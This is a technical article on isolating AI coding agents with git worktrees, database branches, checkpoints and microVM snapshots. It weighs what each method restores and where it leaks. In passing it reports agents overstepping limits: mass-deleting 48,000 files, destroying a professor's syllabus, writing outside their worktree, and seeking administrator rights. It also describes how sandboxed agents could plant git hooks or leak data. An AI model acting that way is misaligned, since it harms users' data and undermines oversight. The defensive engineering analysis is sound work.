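# Isolating AI agents from live systems with worktrees, database branches and snapshots

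## What it means to give an agent a copy of a live system

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a database connection or a web service. Agents now write code, change databases and operate running software. They make mistakes, so developers increasingly give them disposable copies of files, databases and whole machines to work in. The developer throws the copy away if the work goes badly. Otherwise, someone has to apply the changes to the live state, which is the files, data and services that real users and other programs depend on.

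Suppose an online shop wants to send order confirmations in each customer's language, and asks an agent to add a `preferred_language` column to the customer table and change the email code to read it. A careful human would do this first in development, a separate system for making and trying changes, and only later in production, the system that serves the shop's customers. The agent would change the table with a migration, a script that alters a database's structure and sometimes its data.

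The agent can touch four kinds of thing: the source files; running processes, such as the web server and the background worker that sends the emails; the database, which holds customers and orders; and outside services, which for a shop include at least a payment company and an email provider.

Source files are easy to copy. Running processes take more effort, but some software can freeze a process, write its memory to disk and later restart it from the same point. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for saving and restoring the state an agent works on. It distinguishes local files and processes, which a system can save and restore, from remote services, which may offer neither snapshots nor an undo. How easily the shop can copy its database depends on the hosting company. Some companies let a customer duplicate a whole database in seconds, while with others the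 shop would have to restore a backup onto a new server. The shop can't copy the payment company's system. The company may offer a test account, but it won't contain any of the shop's real customers.

These parts are also connected. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces how one web request from an agent can set off server code that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. In the shop, a single test order could do all of that. Suppose the agent places the order in a perfect copy of the database, but the copied code still uses the real email provider. The confirmation then goes to a real person, because the copied table holds real addresses. That email is an external effect, a change outside the copied state.

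Copying too little also causes problems, though less obvious ones. Ang and colleagues describe a Python program with an open database connection. If the agent copies only the database, the program keeps using an outdated description of the tables. If it copies only the program, both copies of the program write to the same database. The shop would have the same problem when undoing its change. If it removed the new column but left the new code in place, the email worker would fail because the code uses a column that no longer exists.

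### Commits, branches and merges in git

Programmers solved much of this for source files long ago with Git, a program that records a project's history. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files, with a pointer to the commit before it. A branch is a movable pointer to one commit. Creating a branch means writing 41 bytes to a file, according to Git's *Branches in a Nutshell*, so it takes almost no time or disk space, however large the project is.

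When the agent commits its email code on one branch and a colleague commits a new checkout page on another, the two histories diverge without affecting each other. A merge combines them in a new commit whose parents are the latest commits on each branch. Since every commit records its parents, git can find the last commit the two branches had in common and work out what each side has changed since. If both sides edited the same lines, somebody has to choose what the merged version should contain.

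Git does this only for the files it tracks, which don't include the customer table, the running worker or any password file that the developers set git to ignore.

### Snapshot, checkpoint, fork, rollback

At two o'clock, before the agent starts, the shop takes a snapshot, which saves the current state of its code and database. By twenty past, the agent has added the column and the tests pass, so it takes another snapshot to return to if needed. A snapshot taken for this purpose during the agent's work is called a checkpoint.

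Now the agent has to fill in the column for existing customers. It could guess each customer's language from the delivery country, or set everyone to English and let customers change it. A fork starts an independent copy from a snapshot while the original keeps running, so the agent can try both options. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes building this into the operating system. Several copies would run side by side, and the system would accept the first to commit and invalidate the rest.

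Suppose the country script has a bug and overwrites everyone's phone number. A rollback restores the copy, including the phone numbers, to its state at twenty past two, but it doesn't undo a charge the agent made to a real credit card while testing. The shop needs a compensating action for that, which is a new operation that reverses the effect of an earlier one. In this case it is a refund, and the customer's statement may then show both the charge and the refund. The shop can't reverse an email that has already gone out and can only send a second one to apologise.

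Companies that sell these tools use "snapshot" and "checkpoint" loosely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a checkpoint covers edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. On Replit, a service for building apps with an agent, a checkpoint includes the conversation, the configuration and the database contents, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. But a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and it never restores the production database automatically.

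"Snapshot" and "fork" mean different things in different products, so a feature's name is a poor guide to what it restores. E2B and Daytona both rent out sandboxes, which are environments that limit the files, processes and networks a program can reach. In E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, a snapshot contains the files and memory of a running sandbox. In Daytona's *Snapshots*, it can be a ready-made environment built from a template, a saved disk, or a saved disk plus memory. In the coding tool Kiro, "fork" starts a new conversation from an earlier turn, and restoring files is a separate feature.

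### Copy-on-write

A full copy of a large database takes hours and doubles the storage. Most of the products that hand out database copies in seconds rely on copy-on-write, in which the copy shares the original's data and stores only what later changes. Xata, a company that hosts the open-source database PostgreSQL, describes the mechanism with a database of eight blocks. It goes roughly like this:

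1. The storage system divides the database into blocks and keeps an index of where each block sits on disk.
2. When someone asks for a copy, the system creates a second index that points to the same eight blocks. It copies no data, so the size of the database hardly matters.
3. The original and the copy each read through their own index. For now they read identical blocks.
4. Someone writes to block 3. The system first copies that block, and from then on each index points to its own version. It makes no difference whether the write came from the copy or from the original.
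5. The seven untouched blocks stay shared until someone writes to them.

The result is a database branch, a writable copy of a database as it stood at one moment. Neon, another PostgreSQL host, creates branches slightly differently. According to Neon's *Use database branches as environments*, its storage never overwrites data. Each change creates a new version, and a branch can refer to any earlier one. In *Instantly Copy TB-Size Datasets*, Jain and Clark (2025) use this storage for a public demonstration in which any visitor can, in under a minute, copy a one-terabyte database and alter the copy.

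They also warn that some products use "branch" for a copy of the table structure without any rows. The shop could use an empty branch to test whether its migration runs, but not to see what the country script does to real phone numbers.

To see how much storage branching saves, suppose the shop's database is 100 GB and ten agents each change 1 GB in their own branch.

- With full copies: 100 + 10 × 100 = 1,100 GB
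- With copy-on-write: 100 + 10 × 1 = 110 GB

That is a tenth of the storage, not counting the indexes themselves or any history the host keeps for restores. Neon's *Which managed Postgres services support giving each engineer a full copy* does the same calculation for a 50 GB database with ten branches that each write 0.2 GB. The total is 52 GB, or about $18.20 a month, with restore history billed separately.

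The 1 GB is the weakest figure in the calculation because it has to count every block that a branch changes. A thousand tiny edits scattered over a thousand blocks will copy all thousand blocks. Migrations can copy far more, and the amount may depend on a detail of the change. If the shop gives `preferred_language` a constant default such as English, PostgreSQL adds the column without rewriting the table, as Paquier noted in *pgsql* when the project corrected its documentation. A default that PostgreSQL must compute for each row, such as the current clock time, forces it to rewrite the entire table and its indexes. Changing the type of an existing column does the same, according to the newer wording from Ikeda and Herrera in *Doc*.

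If the customer table and its indexes take up 30 GB, ten agents that each trigger a rewrite bring the total to about 400 GB. In tests, Ang and colleagues found that Neon needed 43 times more storage under workloads with many structural changes.

Changes to the original also add to the storage bill. If production changes 5 GB after the ten branches start, the system must keep the old 5 GB because the branches still read it. Each running branch on Xata or Neon also has its own database server, which adds to the cost.

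### Isolation, confinement and reversibility

People tend to call an agent's set-up "safe" when it has any one of three properties. Isolation means the agent's writes do not reach live state. Confinement means the agent cannot reach live state at all. Reversibility means someone can undo a write that reached live state.

An agent working in a database branch has isolation, but it may still be able to reach production. Suppose the production password is in a configuration file on the same machine, and the shop keeps no backups. Nothing has gone wrong so far because the agent has used the address it was given. But it could connect to production at any moment, and anything it deleted there would be lost permanently.

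Git worktrees have a similar gap. A worktree is a second working directory attached to the same repository, with its own files and branch, and Claude Code can put each agent in one. Anthropic states that Claude Code blocks file edits to the main directory but does not track which files a shell command writes. A `cp` command can therefore still overwrite the developer's files in the main directory.

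Confinement is the stronger property, and complete confinement would also provide isolation, since an agent with no route to production can't write there. In practice, a confined agent can still change production if the barrier surrounds the agent but not the programs that act on its output. For example, the shop's agent can write a migration file even in a sandbox with no network and no passwords. If the shop's release system automatically applies every new migration to production, a faulty one can delete real customers' phone numbers even though the agent never connected to production. Without a backup, the shop can't restore them.

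An agent's changes can be reversible even when the agent is neither isolated nor confined, as when it connects directly to a production database whose host keeps a history. Replit offers this for production databases, with 7 days of history on its Core plan and 28 on Pro and Teams. A bad migration affects customers as soon as it runs, but the shop can restore the database to the minute before. If the error came at two o'clock and someone noticed at three, a plain restore would also remove an hour of genuine orders.

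None of the three properties, as defined here, stops an agent from leaking what it reads. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the word "confinement" for that problem, using it for a program that cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. One of the paper's rules, which is also relevant to the release system, is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must be confined as well.

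Leaks matter because a branch of a production database contains the same secrets as the original. Xata suggests branching from an anonymised copy for this reason. Ang and colleagues separate "state safety", which branching can provide, from "data safety", which requires control over where information flows. An agent working in a perfectly isolated branch could still post the shop's customer list on a public website. The live database would be unchanged, but a rollback would not undo the leak.

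### Four questions to ask of any copy

What is copied? What stays shared? What does it cost? How does work get back?

Suppose the shop uses a common arrangement, with a git branch for the code and a database branch for the data. The copy covers the source files and every customer row. The email provider and the payment company stay shared with the live system unless someone swaps in test accounts, and so does any password the agent can reach. The arrangement requires storage for the changed blocks, a database server for as long as the branch runs, and somebody's time to set it up.

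To bring the agent's work into production, the shop merges the email code with Git. Xata's database branches can't be merged, so the shop discards the branch and runs the same migration again on production. By then there is drift, the difference that builds up between a copy and the live state after the copy is made. New customers have signed up and old ones have changed their details, so the migration runs on rows that the agent never tested. This hardly matters if the migration only adds a column with a constant default. It matters much more if the agent's main output was data, such as 40,000 corrected addresses, because then there is no short script to run again and the shop has to merge rows that may have been edited in both the branch and production.

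## Coding agents on a developer's machine: git worktrees and file checkpoints

Many coding agents run on the developer's own computer, under the developer's account, and edit the same folder the developer has open. This works fairly well with one agent. With two, one may be halfway through renaming a function when the other runs the tests and then tries to fix a failure it didn't cause.

In coding tools, a git worktree gives each agent its own folder, and a file checkpoint lets the developer return files to an earlier version. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends running three to five sessions at once, each in its own worktree. According to GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?*, worktrees are the default mode in the GitHub Copilot app.

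### What git creates when it adds a worktree

Worktrees are older than coding agents. The example in Git's manual is a developer who is in the middle of a messy refactoring when their boss demands an urgent fix.

A normal project folder contains a hidden directory called `.git`, which holds the project's history. In an added worktree, `.git` is a small text file instead:

```
$ cat /home/dev/shop-language/.git
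gitdir: /home/dev/shop/.git/worktrees/shop-language
```

The path leads to a private directory inside the original repository, where git keeps what must differ between worktrees, chiefly HEAD and the index. HEAD records which branch or commit the folder is on, and the index lists the file versions that will go into the next commit. Git uses the original `.git` directory for almost everything else. According to git's page on repository layout, this includes the objects (stored commits and file contents), the references (branches and tags), the configuration, and the hooks (scripts that git runs automatically at set moments, such as before a commit).

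Adding a worktree copies no history, but it writes out every current file again. If the shop has 3 GB of history and 100 MB of current files, each worktree takes another 100 MB. Unlike a copy-on-write copy, a worktree takes extra space even for files that haven't changed.

Worktrees share references, so a commit in one is immediately visible in the others. This sharing can also cause accidents. `git stash` sets unfinished changes aside under a shared reference, so if one agent stashes its work and another then runs `git stash pop`, the first agent's changes land in the second agent's folder.

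Git normally allows a branch in only one worktree at a time. The *Codex Manual*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, explains that two worktrees updating the same branch could lose commits. Suppose two folders are both on `main`, and an agent in one of them makes a commit. The branch now points to the new commit, but the other folder still has the old files. When Git compares those files with the new commit, it shows the difference as edits that undo the agent's changes. The next commit from that folder could include those edits.

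A developer can override the rule with `--force`, or avoid it with a detached HEAD, which puts the folder on a particular commit instead of a branch. The June 2026 edition of Git's manual still describes multiple checkouts as experimental and advises against them for projects that contain other repositories.

### Two agents in two worktrees

Suppose the shop's developer wants one agent to work on customer languages and another on a new checkout page. The project is in `~/shop`, on the branch `main`. These commands create the two folders:

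```
cd ~/shop
git worktree add -b customer-language ../shop-language main
git worktree add -b checkout-page ../shop-checkout main
```

Each `add` command starts a new branch from `main`, creates a folder beside the original and fills it with the project's files. The developer then opens a terminal in each folder, installs the project's libraries and starts an agent. For the language agent:

```
cd ~/shop-language
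npm ci
claude
```

Both agents can now edit `email.js` without seeing each other's version. When the language agent finishes, it commits its work:

```
git add -A
git commit -m "Send order emails in the customer's language"
```

The checkout agent does the same in its own folder. After reading the changes, the developer merges both branches and removes the folders:

```
cd ~/shop
git merge customer-language
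git merge checkout-page
git worktree remove ../shop-language
git worktree remove ../shop-checkout
```

If both agents edited the same lines of `email.js`, the worktrees only postpone the conflict until the second merge. Deleting the worktree folders doesn't delete the branches or their commits.

### What a new worktree lacks, and what it still shares

A new worktree contains only the files that git tracks, and in most projects git is set to ignore many of the files needed to run the project. workmux, a tool for running agents in worktrees, describes new ones as starting "broken", with no `.env`, no `node_modules` and no dev server. The `.env` settings file often holds passwords and the address of a database, `node_modules` holds a JavaScript project's installed libraries, and the dev server serves the developer's private copy of the site.

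The libraries can take up more space than the code. GitHub warns that each worktree needs its own copy of them and that the computer can fill up very quickly. Suppose the shop has 100 MB of source files and 900 MB of libraries, so each worktree takes 1 GB. By default, Codex keeps up to 15 worktrees and Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, keeps up to 25. At those limits, the developer would have 15 GB or 25 GB of mostly identical files.

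Linking every worktree to a single set of libraries saves space, and workmux can do this. Cursor's *Worktrees* advises against it because it can cause problems in the main folder. An agent that upgrades a library through the link also upgrades it for every other folder that shares it. Cursor recommends using a faster package manager instead, such as pnpm or bun.

Copying `.env` is easier. Claude Code copies any ignored files that the developer lists in `.worktreeinclude`, and Cursor runs set-up commands from `worktrees.json`. But a copied `.env` gives every agent the same passwords and database address. One of Cursor's sample set-ups copies `.env` and then runs the project's database migrations. If `.env` points to a single database on the developer's machine, the set-up for every new worktree will migrate that database. An extra `preferred_language` column would probably not affect the shop's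 other agents, but if an agent's branch removed a column, the application would break in every other worktree. The agents will keep sharing data unless the developer gives each worktree its own database.

Ports cause a similar problem. A port is a numbered address on a machine, and normally only one program can listen on it. In *How to work with worktrees?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Ingvar complained that agents always try to use the same dev server on port 3000. If a second server tries to start on that port and fails with an error, no harm is done. It's worse if the checkout agent finds a server already running there, opens the page and spends an hour testing the language agent's code.

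Build caches inside the project folder start empty in a new worktree, so the first build may be slow. Caches in the developer's home directory remain shared.

### Why a worktree does not confine an agent

A worktree is just a folder, so an agent working in one still runs under the developer's account and can access anything that account can, including the main folder and other agents' worktrees. In January 2026, a user on Cursor's forum reported that parallel agents were writing to the root repository instead of their worktree.

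Claude Code blocks direct edits to the main folder, as well as commands that start there or point git there, for example with `git -C`. It also blocks a command if it can't verify from its text that any git operation stays inside the worktree. Anthropic says users can't turn this last check off. Only a sandbox or a permission rule would stop `cp` from copying files into the main folder.

Even a sandboxed agent needs write access to the shared `.git` directory to commit. Unless the sandbox protects the hooks, the agent could add a hook that git would run with the developer's full permissions the next time the developer committed in the main folder.

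Git's configuration can also name a filter, a shell command that git runs on files as it writes them to a folder. Claude Code used to run the repository's own filters whenever it created a worktree. Since version 2.1.247 it has skipped them, because anything able to write to the repository, "including Claude", could have added one. According to *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026* (2026), Codex users who scripted their own worktrees had to disable hooks and filters by hand until OpenAI merged code that day to create worktrees automatically.

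Permissions can also outlast the worktree in which they were granted. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves the rule in the main folder's settings, and the rule then applies in the main folder and in every other worktree of the repository. A developer who approves a risky command because the worktree is disposable therefore also approves it for the main folder.

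### How worktrees disappear

`git worktree remove` won't delete a folder that contains modified or untracked files unless the developer adds `--force`. But ignored files don't count as untracked. If an agent spent an hour preparing a file of sample orders in an ignored folder, the command would delete it without a warning.

Tools that create worktrees automatically also have to decide when to delete them, and their rules differ.

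In Claude Code, `claude --worktree checkout-page` creates a folder under `.claude/worktrees/` and a branch called `worktree-checkout-page`. By default, the branch starts from the main branch on the remote (the server copy of the repository), so it lacks commits the developer hasn't uploaded. A setting makes it start from the developer's current commit instead. When the user leaves an interactive session, Claude Code checks the worktree for changed files, untracked files and new commits. It deletes an unnamed worktree that has none of these, and otherwise asks the user what to do.

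Choosing "remove" in Claude Code deletes both the worktree's folder and its branch, including any commits that exist only on that branch. The equivalent git command deletes the folder but keeps the branch. An expert could probably still recover the deleted commits for a while, since git doesn't erase the underlying objects immediately.

Claude Code also makes worktrees for background sessions and for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. It locks these worktrees while they are in use and periodically deletes old ones. Anthropic says this cleanup skips any that contain changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits. It also skips worktrees that the developer made by hand.

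When a machine has more than 25 worktrees across all its projects, Cursor deletes the older ones, including any it finds that the developer made with `git worktree add`. Cursor documents no exception for uncommitted work, so a developer could lose a half-finished change left in an old worktree. The command `/best-of-n` makes the limit easier to reach because it gives the same task to several models and creates a worktree for each. Running nine such tasks with three models creates 27 worktrees.

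Codex puts its worktrees in a separate directory and starts them with a detached HEAD, so that several can begin from the same branch. It also copies any uncommitted changes on the starting branch. The Handoff feature moves a conversation and its code, except ignored files, between a worktree and the developer's main folder. Codex deletes a worktree when the user archives the conversation or when the total exceeds the limit of 15, but it keeps those whose conversations are pinned or still running. Before deleting a worktree, it saves a snapshot of the work, which the user can restore by reopening the conversation.

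*Codex App Guide (2026)* reports that OpenAI moved the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on July 9, 2026, and that existing projects and conversations carried over. Of the three companies, only OpenAI documents saving a copy of unfinished work before deleting it.

### Claude Code's checkpoints

Worktrees separate agents from each other. Checkpoints let a developer restore files to an earlier state, such as how they were twenty minutes ago, which worktrees don't do.

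Claude Code makes a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. Just before the agent changes a file with an editing tool, Claude Code backs up only that file, not the whole project. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* lists three such tools. Write creates or overwrites a file, Edit changes part of a file, and NotebookEdit changes cells in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results.

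To go back, the user types `/rewind` and picks an earlier prompt. Claude Code can then restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring the files returns edited files to their earlier contents and deletes any the agent has since created with those tools. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and, by default, deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

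One checkpoint per prompt is enough for a developer who gives short instructions and reads each result. But if an agent works for three hours on a single prompt, the only checkpoint for that work is the state before it started.

Claude Code's checkpoints miss files changed by shell commands because a command doesn't have to name the files it changes. When the agent uses an editing tool, it has to name the file, so Claude Code can back up that file. But a command like `python fix_templates.py` might change one file or ten thousand, and Claude Code can't determine which ones from the command. It could back up the entire project before every command, but that would be slow in a large project.

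The gap can leave the files in a combination that never existed. Suppose the shop's agent renames the function `sendMail` to `sendLocalised`. It uses Edit on `email.js`, which defines the function, and then runs the text-replacement command `sed` to change the name in 40 other files. If the developer rewinds, Claude Code restores the old name in `email.js` but leaves the new one in the other 40. Order emails stop working in the developer's copy, even though the rewind succeeded. A git commit made before the agent started would have let the developer restore all 41 files, provided git tracked them.

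Rewinding also doesn't undo edits made by most subagents. It skips any file that is a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere) or a hard link (a second name for the same data), and shows a warning. Checkpoints normally don't capture changes made by the developer or another session, unless those changes affect files that the current session also edits. Anthropic recommends checkpoints for quick recovery within a session and git for anything permanent.

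### Checkpoints in a hidden git repository

Other tools, such as Kiro, save checkpoints in a hidden git repository, separate from the project's own. At each checkpoint, the tool commits the project's files there without changing the developer's branches or history. Git compares the files on disk with the last commit, so it detects changes whether they were made by an editing tool, `sed` or a Python script. A hidden repository could restore all 41 files after the renaming accident.

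Checkpointing the whole project has drawbacks. The tool has to scan the project at every checkpoint, which takes time if the project is large. Each checkpoint also includes the developer's own edits, so restoring an older one can undo the developer's work along with the agent's. Claude Code would leave a file alone if only the developer had edited it. If the hidden repository follows the project's ignore rules, it won't contain `.env` or a local database file.

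Checkpoints of either kind offer little protection if they are on the same disk and under the same account as the project, because a command that wipes the developer's home directory could delete them too. Cloud services can avoid some of these gaps by storing a snapshot of the whole machine elsewhere.

### The 48,000 files and the syllabus

In one 2026 incident, an agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. That is about 466 files a second, too fast for separate tool calls, so the agent almost certainly used a shell command or script. Claude Code's checkpoints track three tools, none of which can delete a file, so checkpoints like these would have saved few files, at most those the agent had already edited in that session.

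A hidden git repository would have done much better. It would have kept a copy of every project file that git didn't ignore, as of the last checkpoint, unless the deletion also reached the repository.

A worktree would have helped only if the command affected files inside it and not elsewhere on the disk. The developer could then have deleted the folder and made another from the last commit, but would have lost any work the agent hadn't committed.

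It's hard to judge the damage from the number of files. A single `node_modules` folder can contain tens of thousands of files, and one install command restores them. Losing 48,000 client documents would be far worse. The count and the time don't show what the files were, whether git tracked them or whether anybody had a backup.

In the other incident, a law professor lost a syllabus. That's only one document, but it may have been harder to recover, because law professors are less likely than programmers to keep their files in git. Without a repository, `claude --worktree` normally stops with an error, and OpenAI says Codex runs its scheduled tasks directly in the project folder, so I doubt a worktree would have helped much.

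 A file checkpoint like Claude Code's needs no repository, which makes it the more promising protection for somebody in the professor's position.

`/rewind` would have restored the syllabus if it was plain text and the agent overwrote it with the Write tool. A Word document is a compressed archive, which an agent would normally change by running a script, and in that case there would have been no backup to restore. There would also have been no backup if the agent deleted the syllabus with `rm` or replaced it with `mv`, whatever its format. A hidden repository could have restored the file in all of these cases if the tool had created one for that folder and made a checkpoint before the loss. The loss alone isn't enough to determine the file's format or the command that destroyed it.

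## Running agents in the cloud: containers, microVMs and snapshots of a running machine

A cloud service can give each agent its own Linux machine and save, copy or delete that machine as a unit. The saved copy, called a snapshot, includes changes made by shell commands, and the service can keep it where the agent can't reach it.

These machines run on hardware that many customers share, so the service also has to stop an agent's code from escaping its machine. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an engineer on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, recommends treating all model-written code as untrusted. Even an agent that isn't malicious may try to obtain administrator rights to finish its task.

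### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the memory, disks and network. Programs get access to these by making system calls to the kernel. Containers, gVisor and microVMs differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

A container is a group of ordinary processes to which Linux gives a restricted view of the machine. The shop's agent might see three processes and a small set of files on a host that runs thousands of processes. Limits on processor time and memory stop a runaway program from using up what other containers need. But all the containers on a host use the same kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can reach other customers' data. The operator can block system calls that look dangerous, though Bhardwaj points out that nobody can predict which calls an agent will need, so a strict filter may break a legitimate tool.

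gVisor, a Google project, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host. This substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that intercepts system calls and does most of the kernel's work itself. An attacker who finds a bug in the Sentry still needs a second bug to take over the host.

A microVM is a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel, which the processor's hardware keeps separate from the host's. An agent with full control of that kernel would still have to break the virtualisation layer or the monitor, the host program that imitates a disk and a network card for the guest, to reach the host. Such escapes have happened, but they are harder than escapes from a container. The "micro" refers to the monitor, because one like Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, imitates very few devices. The guest can be as large as the customer likes.

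According to InfoQ (2026), Cloudflare uses containers, Google uses gVisor, and Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS use virtual machines, with Hyper-V and Firecracker respectively.

Stronger isolation used to mean much slower startup. According to AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*, the June 2026 announcement of its microVM service, conventional virtual machines take minutes to start and containers take seconds. A gVisor sandbox has no machine to boot, so it starts about as fast as a container, but each system call it intercepts takes extra time. Firecracker microVMs start much faster than conventional virtual machines. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, a 2021 paper by engineers working on AWS Lambda, reports that booting a minimal system took about 200 milliseconds. Loading and preparing the customer's code then took from 20 milliseconds to 60 seconds. Restoring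 a snapshot of a machine that had already done this took as little as 4 milliseconds.

Memory use is harder to reduce. A container doesn't need a second operating system in memory, and the host can reuse whatever memory the container's programs release. A microVM's guest tends to keep memory it has used, and the host has to reclaim it through a special driver. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes 4 GiB guests that seemed to need little memory until agents started compilers and browsers in them. Each guest could then occupy several GiB of the host's memory, even though Firecracker itself used little.

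Bhardwaj advises new companies to start with microVMs anyway, because engineers can often fix slow software but can't undo a security breach. He used to work on crosvm, the monitor Firecracker descends from, so he isn't neutral. Still, his argument is strong for a service that runs strangers' code side by side, and weaker for a developer running one agent on a spare machine.

All three kinds of sandbox protect the host and its other customers, but they don't protect the shop's live database from an agent that has a network connection and the production password.

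### Saving a running machine

Cortex, which built a service for running coding agents, describes how it saves a Firecracker microVM:

1. It pauses the machine, so that nothing changes during the save.
2. Firecracker writes the state of the processor and virtual devices to a small file, `state.bin`.
3. Firecracker writes the guest's memory to `mem.bin`.
4. Cortex copies the disk, which Firecracker leaves to its user.
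5. Cortex puts the pieces in storage as one snapshot and destroys the machine, which frees the host.

To resume, it loads all three pieces into a new microVM, perhaps on a different host. The programs continue from the instruction where they stopped. Loading the same snapshot into two microVMs produces a fork.

Simple snapshots, which copied all of a machine's memory and disk, were too large to be practical. A machine with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could produce a snapshot of about 144 GiB, and Cortex had to move all of it each time a user left and came back.

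AWS's microVMs go through the same cycle automatically. In the announcement's example, AWS suspends a machine after 15 minutes without a request and resumes it when the next request arrives. AWS limits each machine to 32 GB of memory, 32 GB of disk and eight hours of total running time.

### When the files go back but the memory doesn't

Saving memory adds a lot of work, and it's tempting to save only the files. Suppose the shop's agent keeps a Python session open and loads a customer list into it. It means to fill in a language for each customer but writes to the wrong column:

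```
>>> customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
>>> customers["phone"] = guess_language(customers["country"])
>>> customers.to_csv("customers.csv", index=False)
```

The agent notices and restores the files from a checkpoint. `customers.csv` is correct again, but the variable `customers` is in the session's memory and still has languages where the phone numbers should be. The agent then fills in the right column and saves:

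```
>>> customers["preferred_language"] = guess_language(customers["country"])
>>> customers.to_csv("customers.csv", index=False)
```

This puts the bad phone numbers back on disk.

Python also keeps imported code in memory. If a rollback deletes a module that the agent wrote, the open session can keep using it, so a test that imports the module can pass there but will fail in any new session.

Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent appends 500 orders to a file and then returns the session to a point before the append. The session has no record of the append, so the agent repeats it and the file contains every order twice.

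The agent can avoid a mismatch by closing the session, restoring the files and rerunning its earlier commands in a new session. This gives a correct result if the commands behave the same way the second time, but it takes longer the more commands the agent has to rerun.

### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, first posted May 2026) starts from a measurement of how much an agent changes between checkpoints. The agents fixed software bugs by tree search, trying several next steps, scoring the results and returning to whichever earlier state looked most promising. On average, one step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. If a system copies everything at each step, nearly all the data it copies is therefore unchanged.

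DeltaBox runs inside a Firecracker microVM and has separate mechanisms for files and processes.

The file mechanism, DeltaFS, extends overlayfs, a Linux file system made of stacked layers. Programs see the topmost version of each file, and only the top layer accepts writes. At a checkpoint, DeltaFS freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the older stack and adds a new empty layer. Neither operation copies any files, so the project's size doesn't matter. When the agent later edits a file from a frozen layer, DeltaFS copies only the 4 KB blocks that change.

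Standard overlayfs fixes its stack of layers when it is mounted. Changing the stack means closing every open file and restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the tested workloads. DeltaFS switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds while the files stay open, and redirects each open file to the right layer the next time a program uses it.

The process mechanism, DeltaCR, relies on `fork`, a Unix operation that duplicates a process by copy-on-write. At a checkpoint, the agent's process forks, and DeltaCR freezes the duplicate as a template. To roll back, DeltaCR kills the current process and forks the template, which stays frozen for later rollbacks. DeltaCR also saves the process to disk in the background with CRIU, a Linux tool for saving and restoring running processes. DeltaBox restores the process from that copy if it has discarded the template to free memory.

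A third component coordinates the two. It takes each checkpoint between actions, when the agent's process is idle. After a rollback, it waits until the files have switched back too before giving the process a new command. In the customer-list example, the variable and the file would both return to their earlier state.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five other ways of restoring both files and processes. They replayed recorded agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. These are the mean times:

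| Method | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, replay earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker incremental snapshots with a copy-on-write disk | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox, Tencent's microVM sandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, run on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

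In the replay method, copying files took only 4% of the restore time. Restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and rerunning the earlier commands took 51%.

E2B's 425 milliseconds and the 4 milliseconds that the AWS engineers reported for a Firecracker restore are measured to different end points. Dong and colleagues measured until the agent inside the machine responded, and that wait made up 61% of E2B's time. DeltaBox avoids the wait because its microVM never stops running.

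DeltaBox also checkpoints while the agent waits for the language model's reply, so the agent loses no time to it. Runs averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. At the speeds in the table, these would take E2B about 40 seconds, while DeltaBox would delay the agent by about 0.05 seconds. In a second test with 12 recorded runs, checkpoints and restores took 41.5% of E2B's total time, while DeltaBox added only 1 to 2% to the time for the model and its actions.

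That 41.5% depends on a fast model. If 40 seconds is 41.5% of a run, the model's replies and the agent's actions together took only about a minute. An agent that spent ten minutes on them would lose about 6% of its time to E2B's snapshots. For an agent that works straight through and rolls back once a day, the difference would be negligible.

The 1.86-millisecond restore relies on `fork`, which copies only the thread that calls it, so a program with several active threads would come back broken. DeltaBox therefore moves the connections to the language model into a separate process, and it uses the CRIU copy if other threads or child processes are still running. If the shop's agent has left a web server running, it won't get the fast restore. CRIU restores averaged 9.29 milliseconds in the tests, but those tests covered discarded templates, not a process with a web server attached.

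Templates also take up memory. Without limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates, delete those the search can no longer reach, or skip checkpoints after read-only commands such as `grep`. Such checkpoints made up 77% of the total in one test. To return to a skipped point, DeltaBox restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and reruns the read-only commands.

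The biggest difference from E2B is that DeltaBox runs all the branches of one task in a single virtual machine with a common kernel, while E2B gives each branch its own machine. DeltaBox also doesn't save files outside the task's repository. These limits seem acceptable for one customer's alternative attempts at one bug, but two customers would still need separate machines. DeltaBox doesn't undo changes outside the machine either, such as a write to a remote database, which is the problem Planarian's checkpoints address.

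### Checkpoint-lite and TimeTravelContainer

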